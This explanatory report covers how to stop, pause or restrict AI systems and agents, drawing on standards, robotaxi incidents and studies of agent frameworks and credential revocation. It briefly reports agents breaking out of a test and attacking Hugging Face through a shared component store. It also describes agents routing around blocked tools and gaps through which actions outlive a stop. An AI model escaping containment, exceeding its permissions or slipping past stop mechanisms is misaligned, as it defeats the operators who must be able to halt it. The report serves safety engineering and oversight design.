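# Mechanisms that put an AI system into a safe state: requirements, testing and protection from misuse

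## What is a controlled state, and what must a mechanism do to reach it?

A controlled-state mechanism lets an authorised person or device throttle, restrict, pause or shut down an AI system and keep it in that state until someone releases it. "Kill switch" is the popular name for a mechanism whose only or final action is shutdown. Other fields have long used similar mechanisms, such as the red button on a machine tool, the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant and the trading halt on a stock exchange. Those fields have decades of experience with such mechanisms and AI has very little, so much of the evidence on how the mechanisms work and fail comes from outside AI.

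A controlled state is a defined condition with bounded behaviour, into which an authorised controller can put a system and in which the system stays until release. A safe state is a controlled state whose remaining risk is tolerable in the circumstances. Suppose an AI system adjusts the cooling pumps of a chemical store, and the operator can pause it, leaving the pumps at their last setting. The pause is a controlled state because the pumps' behaviour is known and doesn't change until the operator lifts the pause. It is also safe on a cool night, when that setting provides enough cooling. On a hot afternoon, the temperature would exceed its limit within the hour, so the pause would be dangerous even though it worked as designed.

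The mechanism consists of everything, including people, that detects the need to intervene, gives the command, carries it out, keeps the system in the controlled state and confirms that it is there.

### The ISO/IEC framework

The closest thing to an official vocabulary is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification that offers guidance for design and use. ISO is the general international standards body, and IEC is its electrotechnical counterpart. Standards New Zealand adopted the specification nationally as *Information technology* (2025).

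ISO/IEC call a system controllable if a controller, meaning an authorised human or another external agent, can intervene in its functioning. The system must be able both to show its states to the controller and to accept and execute instructions that change those states.

The ISO/IEC specification defines a safe state as one "that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control", but it has no term "controlled state". It classes every other state as unsafe, including uncertain ones. Read literally, this definition is very strict because it has no threshold. If a hospital shuts down a model that sorts emergency patients, some of them will wait longer, which is an unwanted consequence, so shutdown would never be safe there. A definition based on tolerable risk would let somebody decide whether longer waits are acceptable that day, given what the model was doing. The specification's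 rule about uncertainty is still worth keeping, so an operator who cannot tell whether a system has stopped should treat it as running.

A system can also be in an out-of-control state, in which it cannot listen for control instructions or cannot execute them. ISO/IEC lists communication failure, defects, resource shortages and security problems as possible causes.

Safety is also distinct from correct operation. In the specification's example, an AI system for credit applications wrongly predicts that a borrower will not repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed at its job, but it has not entered an unsafe state. A system can also be in an unsafe state while doing exactly what its own specification requires, so a mechanism that reacts only to malfunctions will miss some of the most important cases.

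ISO/IEC recommend that a state used for control have a meaning in the system's business logic, last long enough for people to test it and act on it, be observable to qualified staff (through logs, for instance), and be reachable through a defined set of operations. A "restricted mode" that is only named in a presentation meets none of these conditions until someone has written down what the mode permits and how an operator puts the system into it.

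Getting from one state to another is a transition, and the specification takes it apart into target, criteria, process, effects and side effects.

A controlled state is one of a finite set of states that the stakeholders accept. Designers should identify these states during development and test that the system can reach them. ISO/IEC caution that nobody can work out in advance everything a deep learning model might output, so unidentified states can always exist. I would therefore define the controlled state by what surrounds the model (which tools it can reach, whether it is running at all) rather than by a prediction of how the model will behave.

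The criteria are the conditions that trigger the transition. A controller can command it, the system can make it automatically when defined conditions hold, or an outside event can force it. ISO/IEC distinguish sufficient conditions from necessary ones. Pressing a stop button is sufficient if that alone stops the system. A valid login may be necessary, but it doesn't stop the system by itself. Adding necessary conditions makes misuse harder, but it also increases the chance that one of them can't be met in an emergency.

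The process has up to two parts. During launching, the system calls functions, changes parameters and takes up or frees resources, sometimes too briefly to record easily. During adaptation, the surroundings react and the system adjusts until it settles. ISO/IEC gives the example of a vehicle that speeds up and has to correct for changed resistance and stability. Stopping a software agent can also involve adaptation, for instance when other programs keep retrying requests that it no longer answers.

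If the transition succeeds, the system works as specified in its new state. If it fails, ISO/IEC allow the system to revert to its original state, and then to try again or stay there. That suits most transitions but is awkward for a stop, because the controller wants the system out of its original state, so the system needs a second way to stop if the first fails. Side effects are changes to the surroundings, and some are irreversible, such as metal setting in a furnace.

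The specification also defines a control point as a part of the system's interface that accepts controls, such as a function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. A span of control is the set of control points that serves a particular purpose. In a transfer of control, one controller lets go of the control points and another takes them over. This is not yet an intervention. For example, a driver who takes the wheel from an automated car has gained control but has not braked.

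The ISO/IEC specification treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that implements the AI and one that implements controllability. It classes the second as an external agent, so on this view an AI system does not control itself.

### Stop categories and the emergency stop

Machinery engineers have a shorter vocabulary for how to stop. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard for electrical equipment with the number IEC 60204-1, has a clause on categories of stop functions. The equipment maker's help page Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes them as follows:

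- Category 0 cuts the power to the machine's actuators (its motors and other moving parts) immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The choice of stop category matters for a robot arm because the fastest stop is the least predictable. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm in a category 0 stop can leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path and loses power once it stands still. Category 2 has a different weakness, since the machine remains ready to move. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor manufacturer's glossary entry, rules it out for stopping in case of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode.

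The analogy with software is useful. Killing a process immediately resembles category 0, letting it finish its current transaction first resembles category 1, and pausing it with memory and connections kept alive resembles category 2. The analogy is loose, though, because ending a program does not recall the instructions it has already sent elsewhere, while cutting power to a motor does stop it from driving the load.

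*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires that a single human action be enough to start an emergency stop. The stop function must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing other protection such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once active, it must stay active until a person deliberately resets it, and until then no start command may take effect on the stopped operations. Resetting it must not restart the machine.

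ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that nobody has to consider whether stopping will make things worse before pressing the button. The designer must consider this in advance and choose a stop that creates no additional hazards. The standard does not apply where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it does not allow an emergency stop to replace other safeguards.

By default, each stop button stops the whole machine. ISO allows a button to stop only a section if stopping all linked machinery could create new hazards or needlessly disrupt production, provided people can tell which button stops what. Operators of an AI service with many customers and many running agents must also decide how much each stop should cover, but they have no visible machine to guide them.

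### The range of states for AI systems

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that turn its output into actions. Most states between full operation and shutdown limit this connection.

| State | What the controller does | What the system can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Throttled | Caps the rate or volume of work, such as requests per minute or spending per day | The same work, more slowly |
| Capability disabled | Removes a tool, a permission or a subject area | Everything else |
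| Read-only | Withdraws permission to write, send, buy or delete | Look things up and answer questions |
| Paused | Halts new steps but keeps memory and unfinished work | Nothing, until it resumes where it left off |
| Moved to a backup or earlier version | Hands the task to another model, a simpler program or staff | Nothing; the replacement carries on the task |
| Shut down | Ends the processes and closes access | Nothing, until a fresh start |

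The order reflects severity only roughly. A read-only agent can still leak what it reads through its answers, and an earlier version may have faults that the newer one fixed.

An operator that has no controlled state matching an order may have to use a much broader one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes such a case from June 2026. The AI developer Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that sort requests, which diverted those on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. This amounts to disabling a capability. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It disputed that the order was warranted. After training a classifier against the bypass that had prompted the order, it restored access in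 stages, finishing on July 1.

### From detection to confirmation

Reaching a controlled state takes several steps. ISO 13850 (ISO, 1996) shows a short version on a timeline. A person becomes aware that a stop is necessary and initiates it, the stop condition lasts until the reset, and only then can anyone restart the machine. An AI system needs the same steps and a few more.

First, a person, a sensor or a monitoring program must detect that something is wrong. ISO/IEC list three ways to observe a system: the controller queries its parameters, receives signals from it, or watches its physical behaviour. Queries and signals depend on the system's own reporting, so a fault in the system can also hide the problem from the people watching it. Whoever detects the problem may also be unable to stop it at its source. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform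 Hugging Face, Perez notes, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Then someone with authority, or an automatic rule, decides to intervene and picks the target state. The command carries that decision to the control points, and execution changes what the system is doing. Command and execution are easy to confuse on a dashboard, where a switch may show "off" as soon as the command is sent, even if the system has not changed yet.

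Holding keeps the system in the controlled state. Much server software restarts failed programs automatically, so a stop without a hold may last only a few seconds. Confirmation is evidence, preferably from a source other than the system itself, that the system has reached the intended state and remains there. The last step is release, a separate, authorised decision to let the system leave the state.

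The mechanism works only if all six steps work. If each step worked 99 times in 100, independently of the others, all six would work about 94 times in 100. The steps' delays also add up.

### Two opposite errors

A mechanism can fail to work when it is needed, which engineers call failure on demand. It can also activate unnecessarily, which is called spurious activation, because of a fault, a mistake or malice.

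Perez illustrates both with a simple mechanism, the stop button beside an escalator. Early on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The failure occurred between seeing the hazard and deciding to act, not in the hardware. Because anyone can press the button, the opposite error is also possible. Someone can press it without cause, and the sudden stop can itself injure riders.

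Measures that reduce missed stops tend to increase needless ones, and vice versa. More stop buttons, more sensitive alarms and fail-safe designs, in which a fault such as lost power or signal itself leads to the safe state, make missed stops less likely but needless stops more likely. Locks and approval steps have the opposite effect. The balance depends heavily on the target state. An operator can tolerate many false alarms if each one only slows a system down, but very few if each one shuts down a hospital's software.

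Both errors, and the chain between detection and release, set the requirements for a mechanism:

- a suitable target state, tolerable in the circumstances in which people will use it;
- full reach, so that no copy, tool or pending action carries on outside it;
- speed, measured against how fast the harm develops;
- reliability, in both directions;
- independence from the AI system and from the faults that might make a stop necessary;
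- access control, so that the right people can trigger it and others cannot;
- controlled release, so that neither a reset nor an automatic restart returns the system to work;
- testability, because a safeguard that people rarely use can be broken for a long time before anyone finds out.

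## Which state is safe?

Switching a system off stops both the harm it was doing and its useful work, and leaves the surroundings as they are at that moment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss when it coincides with worst-case conditions in the environment. For example, a stationary car is harmless in a parking bay but very dangerous on a level crossing.

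Legislators have mostly left others to work out which state is safe for each system. The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such provisions are rarely detailed enough to settle what counts as one.

### Choosing a state for each situation

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, done before any harm occurs. To choose a target state, analysts list the situations in which someone might need to intervene and the states the system can reach. For each combination of situation and state, they work out what would happen next, who would be exposed to harm and how long people would have to react.

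Take again the invented AI system that adjusts the cooling pumps of a chemical store, and suppose that the cooling circuit can also leak.

| Situation | Pumps stay at last setting | Pumps off | Pumps at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool night | Tolerable | Tolerable for some hours | Tolerable, wastes electricity |
| Hot afternoon | Too hot within the hour | Too hot even sooner | Tolerable |
| Coolant leak | Leak continues | Leak slows, store heats up | Leak gets worse |

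Full power is a good default because in most situations its only drawback is the electricity it uses, but it is the worst choice during a leak. None of the three states is tolerable for long during a leak, so the design needs a fourth, such as switching to a second cooling circuit with its own pipes. The AI system can be off in every cell of the table, since a simple thermostat or a fixed switch could hold the pumps in any of these states. The operator therefore makes separate choices about the AI system and the equipment it was controlling.

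Having a different safe state for each situation only helps if someone or something can tell the situations apart in time. If the store has no leak sensor, the designer has to pick one state for both hot afternoons and leaks, or leave the decision to a person on site.

### Systems that have to keep running

Some systems have no safe "off" state. An airliner's flight controls have to work until the aircraft is on the ground, so engineers design them to lose functions gradually. If some of the flight computers fail, the others take over. After further failures the aircraft may lose its automatic protection against stalling, but the pilots can still steer. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps doing its job after a fault. If it continues with reduced functions, they call this degraded operation.

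An AI system that sorts emergency patients or balances an electricity network also needs a fallback. Perez recommends redundancy and fallbacks that do not rely on AI. Such a fallback could be a fixed set of rules or trained staff, but it needs enough capacity for the load. Twenty nurses who can sort one hospital's patients by hand cannot do it for thirty hospitals that lose the same AI service at once. Staff who have not done the task for two years may also be slower than the plan assumes.

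A company that hosts an AI model for many customers may not know who depends on it. The company sees accounts and request volumes, but it may not see that one account belongs to a pharmacy checking for dangerous drug combinations. To analyze the hazards of a pause, the company therefore needs to find out from customers what they will do when the model stops answering.

Traffic lights are a service with an agreed fallback. When they go dark, American drivers treat the junction as a four-way stop. This works because drivers know the rule in advance, though it works less well as traffic gets heavier.

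### Shutdowns that must follow a sequence

Perez's classification of stops uses an escalator as the example of a simple stop and a process plant as the example of a sequenced one. The order of shutdown matters, for instance, in a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat. If an operator cuts all power at once, the feed stops, but so do the stirrer and the cooling, while the material already in the vessel keeps reacting. Heat builds up and speeds up the reaction, which then produces more heat. Chemical engineers call this thermal runaway, and it can burst the vessel.

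A safer shutdown might go as follows:

1. Close the feed valves, so that no new material enters.
2. Keep the stirrer and the cooling running while the remaining material reacts.
3. If the temperature still rises, add a substance that stops the reaction or empty the vessel into a safe container.
4. Once the contents are cool, lower the pressure.
5. Stop the stirrer and the cooling last.

Each step depends on the result of the one before it, so the controller has to check a measurement before it moves on. The cooling also needs a power supply that will survive whatever made the shutdown necessary. Similarly, in a category 1 stop, a machine keeps its power until it has come to rest, but a reactor may need power for hours. Plants often assign the shutdown to a safety controller separate from the computers that run production, although attackers have targeted these controllers too.

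A sequence can also get stuck halfway and leave the plant in an intermediate state that nobody chose as a target. Analysts therefore need to consider what happens at each step if the next one fails.

Software also has sequences of this kind. Suppose an AI agent is moving customer records to a new database. It copies the records, checks the copies, switches the customers over and deletes the originals. Stopping the agent during the copying does little damage, but stopping it during the switch could leave some customers writing to the old database and others to the new one, so that neither holds a complete set of records. The operator could delay a stop command until the switch is finished, provided the switch is short and isn't itself causing harm.

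### The minimal risk condition and the Cruise collision

In automated driving, the target state is called the "minimal risk condition". SAE International, an engineering association, defines it in SAE J3016, its recommended practice on driving automation terms. Koopman (2024) quotes the core of the definition in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* as a "stable stopped" condition "to reduce the risk of crash". A driver or the automated system brings the car to this condition when the car cannot or should not finish its trip.

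Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, need not carry the lowest risk available, and that safety is not the subject of SAE J3016. The minimal risk condition is thus a controlled state that may or may not be safe. Its definition allows a stop in the lane or at the side of the road.

The difference between the two mattered in San Francisco on the evening of October 2, 2023. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with the authorities afterwards, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman combined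 the two investigations into a single timeline, with times counted from the moment when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. From the impact onwards, it runs as follows:

- At 0 seconds, the car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly classifies the collision as a side impact.
- At 0.23 seconds, the left front wheel runs over her.
- At 1.78 seconds, the car comes to a stop with her underneath.
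- At 1.83 seconds, it starts to pull over towards the side of the road.
- At 3.8 seconds, a wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion.
- Within 5 seconds, remote staff in Arizona connect to the car, which is already moving.
- At 5.8 seconds, the software responds to the wheel slip and slows the car down.
- At 8.8 seconds, the car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

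She survived with severe injuries. The car's first stop was a controlled state and, in hindsight, the right one, but after a twentieth of a second the car drove on to reach another. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors just before the impact. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The car then carried out a manoeuvre that would have suited a light side impact. Even a perfectly reliable mechanism will select the wrong state if its information about the situation is wrong.

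There was a case for pulling over, since San Francisco officials had already clashed with Cruise over cars that blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. But Koopman argues that after such a collision the car should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise says that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US federal vehicle safety regulator, the company described the defect as an attempt to pull out of traffic "instead of remaining stationary".

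### Stay or move?

A simple calculation shows when a stopped car should stay where it is. Let *c* be the harm from staying, such as a blocked lane and delayed traffic. Moving does no harm if the way is clear, but does harm *h* if there is a hidden obstruction, such as a person under the car. If the probability of an obstruction is *p*, the expected harm from moving is *p* × *h*. Staying is better when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, or when *p* exceeds *c*/*h*. If *h* is much larger than *c*, even a small probability of an obstruction is enough to make staying the better choice.

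With *c* = 1 and *h* = 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. If a car's software estimates a 99.8% chance that the way is clear, the remaining 0.2% exceeds the threshold, so the car should stay where it is.

The car can also wait briefly while a person looks through its cameras. Suppose this check costs 0.1 and always detects any obstruction, and that the car then stays put if there is one and moves if there isn't. The expected cost is 0.1 + *p*, which is lower than the cost of moving at once if *p* is above roughly 0.01%, and lower than the cost of staying without checking if *p* is below 90%. Between those values the check is the best choice, which supports Koopman's argument for an override.

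The calculation assumes that *p* is known, but Cruise's software had lost track of the pedestrian and would probably have produced a figure close to zero. A fixed rule, such as staying put after any collision until a person has checked, doesn't depend on that estimate. The value of *c* also rises the longer the car stands there, and it can be enormous on a level crossing or in a burning tunnel. Putting delays and injuries on a single scale is a moral judgement, because it implies that enough delayed drivers can outweigh one injured pedestrian. The calculation also treats each car in isolation.

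### When a whole fleet stops

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis there, described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first sends remote staff a request for confirmation and waits for an answer. This is the brief check from the calculation, and it normally causes little delay. At about 5 p.m., however, requests started to arrive much faster than usual, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at the dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

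Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

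The cautious design worked fairly well for individual cars but less well for the streets as a whole. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, lists an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way, and a transit vehicle that was delayed by 41 minutes. Firefighters had to move another Waymo car at the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

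The city agency counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut from its records. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road, so the operator needs a plan for the state of the vehicles as well as the state of the service.

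Cars that stop for the same reason at the same time also get in each other's way. According to a commentary published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

*c* depends on what the other cars are doing. If a stopped car blocks an ambulance as well as a few drivers, *c* might be 50 instead of 1, and with *h* still at 1,000, the threshold for staying rises from 0.1% to 5%. A single car cannot work out *c* from its own sensors. The check also takes longer, because the cars share the remote staff and each new request lengthens the queue.

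Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars then need not contact remote staff at dark lights. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check during a disaster, when conditions on the streets may be unexpected. The merit of this trade-off depends partly on how long the cars had blocked the roads. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give the city's supervisors that information.

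A larger fleet had a similar failure a few months later. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, citing Reuters, reports that at least 100 robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. Baidu has more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city. Police described a "system failure" and reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk stop on the spot. It also mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

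That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause when service partially restarted in August. If the explanation is right, the fault that stopped the cars also cut them off from the remote staff who might have moved them. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. According to 凤凰网, a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard would require a car to handle the situation with its own onboard system when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

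In *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Roy (2025) reports that two experts, Koopman and Cummings, want additional permit requirements for operators whose fleets exceed a certain size. The San Francisco agency similarly asks for joint exercises and emergency plans that scale with the fleet. Both proposals make sense if the harm from stopping grows faster than the number of cars.

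An AI system can cause problems by being too cautious as well as by not being cautious enough. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one of them drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. In November, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), the company paused its San Francisco service after cars stopped on flooded streets and blocked junctions.

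### Hazard analysis for frontier AI

The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian although investigators identified no broken part. Methods that trace accidents to failed components explain such cases poorly, and Carlucci and colleagues argue that these methods have the same weakness when applied to the most capable AI systems. The researchers therefore tried three methods from systems engineering, which look for hazards in how people, software and organisations interact. They tested the methods on a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose staff use an AI agent to write code.

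One of the methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), maps who controls what and what information they get back. Analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe, even if it is carried out correctly. For the command to kill a running copy of the agent, Carlucci and colleagues highlight the case where it arrives after the agent has produced harmful output. The signal may have been stuck in a queue, or the people in charge may have recognised the danger but taken too long to get a decision through the company's procedures.

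Their analysis also yields a requirement for the target state. If a model turns out to be more capable or autonomous than its safeguards allow for, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones cover. Shutdown is therefore not the only acceptable response. Because the restriction must match the safeguards in place at the time, it is more useful than a fixed "restricted mode".

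Someone must also be able to impose the safe state. When the researchers examined the published governance arrangements with a second method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, they found an authority to pause, restrict or reroute the AI system, but the documents didn't name who held it. They did name someone who could expand a deployment. The researchers note that companies may have assigned the authority internally without publishing it.

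All of this is exploratory. The researchers had no operational data and give no probabilities for the hazards, and other analysts might have drawn the system differently. Their results are a list of things for a company to check against its own arrangements, but the list does not show that any particular company has these problems.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to find ways in which ordinary work can weaken safeguards that function as designed. For example, permission exceptions accumulate, and reviewers get more code to check in the same time. A model upgrade can immediately create a gap, because the monitoring is still based on the old model's behaviour. A read-only mode that was safe for the old model may also be too permissive for the new one, so a company has to choose the safe state again with each upgrade.

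## What has to be stopped when the system is a hosted model or an agent?

A language model produces text, which has no effect until a person reads it or another program executes it. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request to send it. A program with access to a mail account then carries out the request. An operator could prevent the email from being sent by stopping the model, stopping the program or disabling the mail account, but each option leaves different things running.

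### The model and the harness

A hosted model runs on servers its provider controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. If the product is a simple chatbot, stopping the model stops almost everything the product does, because it only converses with users.

An agent has more parts than a hosted model alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the system plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The model does the planning. The harness is the ordinary software that keeps the loop going by passing the model's requests to tools and returning the results.

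The model and the harness usually run on different firms' servers, so stopping one does not stop the other. If the provider stops the model, the harness can still carry out instructions it has already received and retry those that failed. If the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) stops the harness, the model keeps answering other customers.

This division makes an agent easier to stop in one respect. Perez notes that the harness is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it whatever the model produces. The deployer can revoke a credential or cut a connection without understanding or predicting the model's output.

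### The halt points

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the harness's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply. None of them stops the agent completely. A list of what to stop also needs separate entries for credentials, accounts, scheduled jobs and sub-agents (agents to which the first agent delegates work), because each can remain active after the harness stops.

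| Halt point | Who usually controls it | What a halt there stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (running the model to get output) | Model provider | New output from the model | The harness, with the instructions it already has |
| Harness | Deployer or its cloud company | The agent's loop | Work already passed to other programs; a restarted copy |
| Tool permissions | Deployer | Use of one tool | Other tools that lead to the same result |
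| Credentials | Whoever issued them | New uses of a key or token | Other keys obtained with it; work a service has already accepted |
| Network | Deployer or cloud company | Traffic to and from the agent | Local work; work already under way elsewhere |
| Accounts | The service, such as a bank or mail provider | New activity under that account | Activity under other accounts |
| Scheduled jobs | Whoever runs the scheduler | Future runs | A run that has already begun |
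| Sub-agents | Whoever runs them, possibly another company | The delegated work | Jobs and further agents they have started |
| Computing hardware | Data centre or cloud company | Every program on those machines | Copies on other machines |

Blocking a single tool is often a weak measure. An agent that loses its email tool but still has a web browser may be able to open the same mailbox in the browser. This can happen in normal operation, because developers build agents to try another route when the first one fails. Suspending the mail account blocks access through both the tool and the browser.

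An agent's credentials and accounts also need different treatment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all its entitlements. After revocation alone, the agent may still be registered with other services that trust it. De-provisioning is unsuitable for a pause, because the operator may want to release the agent later. I would suspend the identity along with its sessions, so that the agent cannot log back in but its records are kept.

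Cutting the power, or using the off-switches that some researchers want to build into processors, affects every program on the machines, including other customers' programs. A power cut can also corrupt the logs that investigators will need.

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Perez added the communication channel between agents as a further halt point. The agents in that attack communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing such a channel can separate agents from one another even while each is still running.

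### Actions that continue after cancellation

Developers can build a harness on an existing framework, which comes with functions for pausing and cancelling a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The test programs contained no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework.

Five of the six frameworks can ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held up the action awaiting approval, but another action in the same step went ahead, and a person who then clicked "reject" could no longer prevent it. Khan also found actions that took effect after a framework had reported a run as cancelled or timed out. This can happen when a tool runs in its own thread, a strand of work that continues even if the program stops waiting for it.

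These small programs show that the faults exist but not how common they are. When Khan ran real models in unmodified frameworks, the approval fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. But in more natural tasks from an existing benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time, which avoided the fault. This protection depends on how the model happens to behave, and a new model may behave differently.

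Khan judges each action by its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer take the action back by itself. For an email, this is when it is handed over for delivery, and for a payment, it is the request that captures the money. A stop prevents the action only if it comes before the commit point. After that, the only remedy is a new action, such as asking for a refund.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass before its commit point. In the tests, the gate blocked all the faults and added about a millisecond to each change. The gate works only if no action can bypass it, so a deployer has to find every route by which the agent can affect anything.

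### Revoked access that still works

Agents often reach their tools through gateways, which are servers that check an agent's permissions before forwarding its requests. A gateway may keep its own copy of the permissions, and that copy can become outdated when someone revokes them.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system with eight gateways and two receivers, each of which was supposed to pass revocation notices to four of the gateways. They cut the link between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working. Then they revoked the agent's access and sent 225 requests that the gateways should have refused. The disconnected receiver acknowledged the notice and stored it, but its four gateways let through all 112 requests assigned to them, and each request changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions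 and in another 30 on a second set of servers.

The proportion was about half only because the researchers had assigned half the requests to the gateways they cut off. The important result is that the system reported a successful delivery while the agent's access still worked. In a smaller test, a live agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. The gateways allowed 344 further requests when the link was cut, 145 of which changed something, and refused all 31 when it was intact.

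Liu and colleagues also give a short proof that no amount of monitoring at the receivers can solve this. The proof compares two cases in which the receivers store the same notice. In the first case every gateway applies it, and in the second one gateway never gets it. Everything up to the receivers looks identical, so an observer there must give the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one. The researchers therefore count a revocation as complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed the block and no forbidden change has occurred for a set period. A gateway missing from the list could still let requests through.

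A revocation covers only the credential it names, even if it reaches every gateway. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) list other things that can preserve an agent's authority, such as queued messages, timers, reservations and further credentials obtained with the first one. They also note that the usual signs of success prove little, because an acknowledged cancellation shows only that a service accepted the request or tried to act on it, and the end of a process shows only that this one process ended.

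In their tests, an action scheduled before the stop still took effect when the researchers only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority behind the action. The action no longer took effect once they also set up a barrier at the service it was meant to act on. The test suite had just 17 cases, which the researchers wrote themselves, but the result agrees with those of Khan and of Liu and colleagues in suggesting that a stop is most dependable close to the thing it protects.

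### Coordinated shutdown

The operator needs to know all the places where work may still be running. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes a procedure called coordinated shutdown for environments in which researchers test AI agents. It relies on a record of all the work that each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. The agents must not be able to change this record or the shutdown controls.

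When a stop condition occurs, a shutdown controller uses the record to find the related work. It cancels running and pending tasks, revokes access, and disables schedules and any saved instructions or changed settings that could restart the work. An independent verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Lu adds that an urgent stop should not wait for this verification.

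The order in which components are stopped can matter. If a program is set to start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, the controller has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the agent provides a service that has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops.

Lu describes a design but reports no trial of it. The design suits a test environment better than an ordinary company, because the people running a test can control nearly everything the agent touches. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has this control only over its own agents. When agents from several organisations work together, one organisation's shutdown controller has to request that the others stop their part.

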